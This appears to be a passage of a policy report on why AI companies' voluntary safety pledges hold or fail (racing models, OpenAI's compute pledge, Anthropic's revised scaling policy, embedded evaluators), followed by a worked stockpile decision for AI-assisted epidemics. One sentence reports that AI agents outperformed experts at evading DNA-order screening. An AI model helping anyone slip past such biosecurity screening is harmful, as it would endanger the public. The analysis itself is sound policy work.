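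Laboratory leaders have described a different game from the prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would do better to continue while the others paused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve.

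*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when each description fits. In its model, two firms develop a technology that could destroy both businesses, and a firm that stops can't restart. If the danger is low relative to the profits, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the danger is high, it wants to stop only if its rival does too. When each firm can immediately see what the other does, neither continues past the point where another month's percentage gain in profits is smaller than that month's percentage chance of disaster. For example, if another month adds 2 percent to profits, they may continue until that month carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. This limit protects the firms' profits but doesn't account for harm to anyone else.

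When detection is slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its rival to notice a stop in time to copy it. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop, both race in every equilibrium (an outcome in which neither gains by changing course alone). At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still.

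### How long a secret can last

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can resume development after a pause, as laboratories usually can. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. The firms can pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research does, or they can race. New AI models stay secret until release, so a firm that breaks a pact to pace itself builds up a lead before its rival notices. Both firms race from then on.

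The formulas give the longest period of secrecy the pact can survive. Suppose a firm working at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30 percent a year. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as technology can, and that firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year.

| Hazard per year once technology outruns safety | Longest secrecy the pact survives |
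|---|---|
| below 10% | none; both race |
| 11% | 5 months |
| 12% | 11 months |
| 15% | 2 years 4 months |
| 20% | nearly 6 years |
| 25% or more | any length |

With these invented inputs, a greater danger makes the pact easier to keep, because the two firms have more to lose. A hazard of 8 percent a year gives a 33 percent probability of disaster within five years, yet no pact would last, however quickly the firms detected cheating. Voluntary restraint is therefore least reliable where the danger is serious for the public but still tolerable for the firms. In the model, both firms know the hazard, but real firms would disagree about it.

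Between those extremes, earlier disclosure can save a pact that would otherwise fail. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each firm could report progress before release. A firm that has fallen behind can also weaken a pact. In their pacing arrangement, the follower always races to catch up, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the same pressure.

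### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power shows the weakness of a promise that nobody can check. In July of that year, the company set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent.

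That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the promise as a commitment to use at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources for safety work across the company. OpenAI told US senators that it had never meant the promise for a single team.

If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a laboratory would have on average about 46 times its starting amount over four years. The two versions would differ by the same factor. A fifth of the starting amount would be less than half a percent of everything the laboratory used, compared with 20 percent under the version based on the growing total. Computing power that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received in July 2023 would raise the smaller figure, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

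If the "low double-digit percentage" that Jason Kwon gave the Australian inquiry is right, OpenAI is now far above what the original wording requires, and below the 2024 version unless other safety work makes up the difference. The company does not appear to have published a tally for either version. The original term runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could still settle the question by stating how many hours of computing time it promised and how many it has used. Until it does, a rival that wanted to match the commitment would not know how much computing time to promise.

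### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise was easier to check, and the company withdrew it openly. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause development if a model reached a new level of danger before adequate protections were ready. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's main reason as a collective action problem. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed alone. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

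Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates recommendations for the industry from the company's own plans. It includes a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In earlier versions, Anthropic had already reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Gan's model offers a rough test of Anthropic's argument that acting alone achieves much less. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace that a rule binding all three would set, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they give to capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. Anthropic is therefore right, but a reduction of 18 percentage points would still be a large benefit.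 The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and if it were smaller, they would react to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

The model also treats all laboratories as equally careful. Anthropic's case is stronger if it is more careful than its rivals, because the public then loses something when Anthropic drops out of the lead. But every laboratory can believe that it is more careful than its rivals.

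Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its word by dropping its commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. One critic recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024, supported the change. He now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He did not work at Anthropic when it made the original promises.

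The company already faced competition in 2023, so competition alone cannot explain why a promise that made sense then no longer did. The company may have hoped that others would adopt equally strict promises or that governments would require them. Neither happened, which is a reasonable ground for changing course. But a company that abandons its most demanding promise when it becomes hard to keep gives rivals less reason to believe its next one, and Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that low trust makes racing unavoidable.

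### Changes that readers miss

Companies also weaken commitments without drawing attention to it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Of the material changes, 64 percent could not be fully identified from the developer's own account of the revision, and 30 percent did not appear in it at all. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Weakenings went unidentified more often than strengthenings (70 percent versus 52 percent). Developers also changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label.

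The exact percentages depend on judgements about what counts as a material change. An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no second person coded them independently. The gap between accounts and texts is large enough that it would remain even with considerable coding error.

Anthropic does better than most here because it publishes marked-up comparisons of recent versions. Zhu traced the revision from 3.0 to 3.1 in full and found five material changes, all visible in the comparison. Someone who read only the company's list of changes would have missed two. California requires developers to explain why they changed their frameworks, but no law yet requires them to list every commitment they altered. Such a list would take little effort to produce and would let rivals and regulators see when a company has retreated from a commitment.

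### The pledges of autumn 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not require companies to publish audit results or slow down.

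| Promise | Carried out by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-level access | a METR team began work in October |
| OpenAI: the same | agreements with four assessors, with narrower access |
| Accord: outside auditors or evaluators at all six companies | announced at Anthropic and OpenAI; nothing comparable is publicly known at the other four |
| Amodei's proposal: industry coordination on pace | no agreed limit |

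Anthropic has gone furthest. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish its own risk assessments, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture would also act as evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. The six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications, but may ask them to remove information in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Only METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, but those at the middle level do not.

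The first results show how much evidence may still be missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that the redactions had affected what it could show. Readers therefore know METR's verdict and know that they haven't seen most of the reasons for it, which is considerably better than not knowing that anything is missing.

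On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. It called them a first phase, so fuller access may follow. A company that has made two promises of different strength can keep the weaker one and say it kept its word.

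Gan also estimates that if the accord led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. But the laboratories would also race faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4 percent. The model probably exaggerates the acceleration, because its laboratories earn nothing from serving customers and so lose no revenue when they move that computing power to research. Gan's more robust point is that auditing safety controls does not change each laboratory's incentive to race.

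### Devices that make a promise hold

Companies and governments can make a safety promise more durable in several ways, and each alters a different part of the two-laboratory game.

| Device | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional promise | nobody ends up investing alone and getting 1 | each can still cheat to get 8 |
| Escape clause with a public trigger | rivals can distinguish a permitted exit from cheating | who decides that the trigger has occurred |
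| Outside verification | the chance of detection rises | what evaluators may tell others |
| Law | cheating pays less than 8 | firms abroad, and harms too large to pay for |

Suppose each laboratory signs a promise to invest only if the other signs too. If B refuses, the promise lapses and A gets 3, no worse than before, which makes conditional promises a good way to begin. If Hassabis meant what he said, and laboratories want to stop whenever their rivals do, such a promise could hold without penalties as long as monitoring is reliable. But if the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would sign and then cheat.

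An escape clause makes a demanding safety commitment less risky for a company, because the company can withdraw if a rival behaves recklessly. The clause should depend on something outsiders can observe, such as a rival releasing a model that independent testers place above a named threshold. If the company decides privately that competition has made the commitment impractical, outsiders can't tell whether its withdrawal is justified. International trade rules include a workable version of such a clause. A government may temporarily raise tariffs in response to a surge of imports, but it must first investigate and publish a report, and the measure expires after a few years unless the government justifies an extension.

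Verification helps only if a rival learns the result, but sharing it conflicts with the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Evaluators can reduce this conflict by reporting whether a company kept its promise without describing how its research works. Rivals would then get the information that sustains cooperation in the repeated game, while the report would leave out much of the information that leads evenly matched teams to cut safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

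Law changes the payoffs directly. In a single round, a fine deters skipping if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the laboratory's gain of 2. The fine must therefore be more than 12 if the chance of detection is one in six, and more than 4 if it is one in two. The audit and reporting laws that governments have begun to pass do more to raise the chance of detection than to penalise neglect. The accord's signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Doing so would still leave each company free to choose its speed. A legal cap on speed, such as the adjustable limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, would apply to every company under the regulator's authority.

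An agreement on pace may also need legislation to be lawful. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking competition law, which exists partly to stop firms from jointly restricting output. American authorities judge joint standard-setting case by case, and Gan suggests keeping agreements on research pace and safety separate from any agreement on prices or output.

### The case for flexible promises

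A strict promise may commit a company to the wrong measures. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when nobody knew which tests would be informative or which protections would work, and some of its promises would have been a poor use of effort by 2026. A strict promise can also distort the evidence. If a company must halt when its tests show danger, its staff have a reason to choose tests that are easier to pass or to interpret borderline results generously. And if only the most careful company makes a strict promise, the promise may slow that company while its competitors continue.

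These are good reasons to keep some freedom over safeguards and thresholds, but they apply much less to reporting. A company loses little to its rivals by listing every change to its policy, and new evidence about AI is unlikely to make the list a mistake. Purely aspirational goals, which Karnofsky now favours, avoid the problems of strict promises, but they don't define a violation that rivals could respond to.

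Notice periods would preserve most of the flexibility. In the two-laboratory game, a laboratory gains by skipping only while its rival is still investing. If it has to announce its withdrawal one round ahead, the rival can stop at the same time, and both get 3 instead of 6. A laboratory that has to give notice therefore has no reason to leave unless its circumstances have changed. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, and Anthropic lists three more versions between then and 26 May. Even three months' notice would have given other developers and governments time to offer something in return for keeping the pledge to pause.

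## A complete worked decision: a stockpile against AI-assisted epidemics

Suppose the health ministry of a country the size of the United States is considering a stockpile of protective equipment and medicines, in case AI helps someone start an epidemic. Nobody has measured that risk, and the stockpile would be of little use unless it were built before the outbreak.

### The danger

No AI-assisted epidemic has happened, so the ministry has to start from forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Participants estimated the probability that people would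 cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some ability by early 2026.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a leading team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of this test, while the latest models score between 55 and 61 percent.

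Most participants expected AI to match the team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey therefore implies that the risk is already 1.5 percent. But Parry and colleagues ran their survey after August 2025, when o3's result was public, and their median was still 0.3 percent. Their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the answer. Perhaps the earlier group took a high test score as a sign of wider abilities that o3 did not have.

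Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk from factors such as how many people could make a virus, how many would try and how often an attack would spread. He considers only individuals and very small groups. If AI let another 10 percent of science graduates make an influenza virus and helped them plan an attack, he estimates that the yearly risk would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The median figures from 11 reviewers were 0.1 and 0.6 percent. He assumes AI would help more than the 2025 novice trial found. He worked on both that trial and the survey, so the three sources are not fully independent.

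Specialists still disagreed about the risk in September 2026. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said that a bioweapon incident affecting society at large was possible within a year. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist, called chatbots' present effect on biological risk "relatively limited", according to a Greek summary of a New York Times analysis (Enikos, *New York Times*). He expects specialised biology models to matter more.

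The ministry can make the decision using two estimates of the risk. The high estimate is the survey's 1.5 percent. The low estimate is 0.42 percent, which is the 0.3 percent baseline multiplied by 1.4, the trial's estimate of how much AI helps a novice with a typical laboratory task. This calculation assumes, for illustration, that the risk of an epidemic rises in proportion to laboratory success, which probably overstates the added risk. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a conversion from laboratory success to risk under which a gain of 1.4 times would add only a third to a half as much risk as the low estimate assumes.

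### The lead time

Protection against epidemics can take anywhere from months to most of a decade to build. The British government announced £1 billion in June 2025 for a biosecurity centre that should open in 2033-34, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm*. A vaccine plant run by Moderna, which the UK government (2026) lists among the past year's progress, opened about three years after the government and Moderna signed their agreement.

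Masks and medicines arrive sooner when few others are buying. Suppose an order placed today would arrive in six months, but one placed after an alarm could take two years because other governments would be ordering too. The ministry can shorten the later wait to six months by paying a manufacturer to reserve production for it.

The ministry cannot time its orders by forecasts of AI progress. Most participants expected the virology result in the early 2030s, so a plan to have protection in place by then would have been about five years late.

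### Acting now or waiting

The ministry is considering two purchases, protective equipment and medicines. Respirators, gowns and similar equipment protect staff and patients against most airborne diseases, whatever their origin. The medicines would work only against a few pathogens that an attacker might choose.

If AI turns out to add no danger, the equipment will still be useful in a natural epidemic, but most of the money spent on the medicines will be wasted. In the act-or-wait formula, S is therefore close to zero for the equipment and large for the medicines. If the equipment would be worth its price without AI, the ministry should buy it now, whatever a study of AI might find. A study is worth doing before buying the medicines if its results would arrive soon enough.

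### The size

Using $10 million per life, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people does $1 trillion of harm. The value of a stock that would cut deaths by 10 percent, counting only the danger that AI adds, is:

| | High estimate (survey) | Low estimate (trial) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without AI | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Yearly risk with AI | 1.5% | 0.42% |
| Added risk | 1.2 points | 0.12 points |
| Added expected loss per year | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
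| Value of the stock per year | $1.2 billion | $120 million |

Both columns use the same number of deaths, value of a life and effect of the stock, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from the choice of evidence about AI. The trial's own interval is also wide, running from 0.74, which would mean that AI hinders novices and the stock has no added value, to 2.62, which would make the stock worth about $490 million a year.

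The $1 trillion loss needs justifying, because the survey set 100,000 deaths as a minimum and did not confine them to one country. Righetti's central estimate for an attack that spreads is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. A country with 4 percent of the world's population, such as the United States, would suffer about 100,000 of those deaths if they were spread evenly, so $1 trillion is a reasonable figure for this ministry. For a country a fifth as large, the loss would be a fifth as much, though the country would also need a smaller stock.

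The 10 percent figure is a guess. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well such stockpiles would work, and Britain's estimate for Tamiflu proved far too optimistic. Suppose the equipment accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points and costs $400 million a year, including storage and replacement, while the medicines account for the other 4 and cost $300 million a year. Suppose also that a natural epidemic of the same size comes once a century. That assumption is cautious, since the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly 100,000 Americans and Covid-19 killed more than a million.

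| Yearly value, $ million | Equipment | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Natural epidemics (1% a year) | 600 | 0 |
| Human-caused epidemics without AI (0.3%) | 180 | 120 |
| Added by AI, low estimate | 72 | 48 |
| Added by AI, high estimate | 720 | 480 |
| **Total, low estimate** | **852** | **168** |
| **Total, high estimate** | **1,500** | **600** |
| Price | 400 | 300 |

The equipment is worth buying across the range of evidence. It would be worth $780 million a year even if AI added nothing to the risk, and it would still pay for itself if it prevented only a little over 3 percent of deaths. Mengesha and colleagues call a capability "no-regret" if it is useful in every future scenario and never backfires. These figures include only protection that the country lacks, so a ministry that is already well stocked should buy less.

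The medicines pass at the high estimate and fail at the low one. The ministry would miss this if it assessed the whole stock at once, because the two purchases together cost $700 million and are worth $1,020 million even at the low estimate. Britain's comparison of every Tamiflu stock with no stock hid the weakness of the second 25 percent in the same way.

Other spending can also be worthwhile whether the risk from AI is high or low. In October 2026 Britain announced £165 million for AI and biosecurity. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that £100 million will go to a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million to surveillance and countermeasures. Earlier detection helps against a natural outbreak as much as against an attack. The laboratory will also receive up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, but The St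 Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the announcement, describes this as model credits, computing power, access and technical support, which cannot be used to buy respirators.

### Preventing the epidemic instead

A stockpile is used after an epidemic has begun, and preventing one may be worth far more. The experts in the 2025 survey put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered it to 0.4 percent if governments also kept frontier models' weights closed, developers protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. If an epidemic caused a $1 trillion loss, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would be worth $8.5 billion a year, compared with $1.2 billion for the stockpile at the high estimate.

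At a risk of 0.4 percent, the medicines would be worth $160 million a year, about half their price. The case for them therefore depends on prevention failing, which is quite possible. The experts' scenario had no frontier model with open weights, but open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025. Screening may also weaken, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on a test of evading it. The United States tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA in autumn 2026. Biosecurity experts gave the policy "tempered praise", according to a summary of *Science*'s coverage in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

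### The rule and the stages for the medicines

The ministry now needs a rule for disputed probabilities only for the medicines. Suppose evidence due in a year will show which estimate is closer to the truth, and reserving production costs $30 million a year. The ministry cannot return medicines it has bought. The table gives the net value of each option over five years.

| Option | If the risk is 1.5% | If the risk is 0.42% | Largest regret |
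|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 1,350 | −594 | 594 |
| Reserve production, decide after a year | 1,020 | −30 | 330 |
| Wait a year without reserving | 600 | 0 | 750 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 1,350 |

All figures are in millions of dollars. The reservation has the smallest maximum regret. It is also the best option on average if the ministry gives the high estimate a weight between 7 and 63 percent, so officials with quite different views can agree on it. If the evidence were wrongly reassuring one time in five, the reservation's maximum regret would rise to 540, still below that of buying at once.

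Each year of waiting adds 330 to the regret if the danger is real, so waiting is better than buying at once only if it lasts less than about 21 months. The 2025 trial began in June and its results came out the following February, so a repeat is feasible in time if the ministry pays for it immediately.

Once the evidence is in, the medicines are worth buying if the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is at least 0.75 percent, since 0.75 percent of $1 trillion, times 4 percent of deaths prevented, is $300 million. The ministry can convert this threshold into a trial result using the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected. The median forecast was 0.7 percent if a quarter of novices with AI completed the three central tasks, and 1.3 percent if half did. A risk of 0.75 percent therefore corresponds to a success rate of about 27 percent.

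A rate of 27 percent would mean 21 successes among 77 people, compared with four in 2025, so a repeat of the same size could easily distinguish 7 percent from 27. The forecasters expected 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030, so if they are right, the ministry will not buy the medicines this decade. But the 2025 survey's participants predicted progress on the virology test about five years too late, so the ministry has reason to check.

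### The evidence to demand

The trial would cost roughly $2 million, less than 1 percent of a year's spending on the medicines. At the same time, the ministry should fund a trial of people with some biology training. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* urges researchers to start piloting this kind of study, but cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what AI does outside a laboratory. The ministry should therefore keep a panel of forecasters and ask them, before each trial's results come out, how each plausible result would change their estimate of the risk.

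Medicine makers hold some of the remaining evidence in their full study reports, and AI developers hold the rest in their biology tests and records of suspicious accounts. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users who want advanced biological capabilities and monitor account behavior. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons.

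The ministry should ask each developer how many conversations it searched as well as how many attempts it blocked, because a company that searches less finds less. It should also ask DNA suppliers which orders they refused. It can make payment to the medicine makers conditional on full reports. It has less power over developers, but it could require these figures from any that wants a government contract or a partnership like the one with Britain's new laboratory.

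### The written rule

The ministry could adopt the following text. The amounts and thresholds come from the calculations above, and another country would have to replace them with its own.

1. First purchase. By 31 March 2027 the ministry will order protective equipment costing up to $400 million a year, including storage and replacement. Every site that holds the equipment will keep records of storage conditions. Hospitals will use the oldest items first. The ministry will also pay up to $30 million to reserve production of the medicines until 31 March 2028.

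2. Trigger for the second purchase. The ministry will order the medicines within 30 days, at up to $300 million a year, if either of these happens:
   - in a trial with at least 75 novices in each group, at least 27 percent of those with AI and fewer than 10 percent of those without it complete the three central tasks of the 2025 trial;
   - the median forecast of the ministry's panel for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths reaches 0.75 percent a year. The ministry will publish the panel's names before it asks any supplier for a price.

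3. Data. The ministry will fund the novice trial, using the most capable models available with their biology filters off, and a similar trial with biology graduates. It will publish both by 29 February 2028. It will pay for no medicine until the maker has supplied every full study report. Developers that hold government contracts will report twice a year on biology tests of all their models, released or not, on the number of accounts they closed for suspected biological misuse and on how many conversations they searched.

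4. Review date. The ministry will decide on the medicines by 31 March 2028 and review the decision every year after that. It will hold an extra review within 60 days if a developer publishes the weights of a model that its own tests could not clear of helping novices make biological weapons. If a trial has not reported by the review date, the panel's forecast alone will decide.

5. Stopping condition. The reservation will end on 31 March 2028 unless the ministry has ordered the medicines or a new trial will report within 21 months. The ministry will renew the medicines only if the panel's forecast, multiplied by the share of deaths they prevent and by $1 trillion, exceeds their yearly price. It will not renew the equipment if a study shows that it prevents less than 3 percent of deaths.
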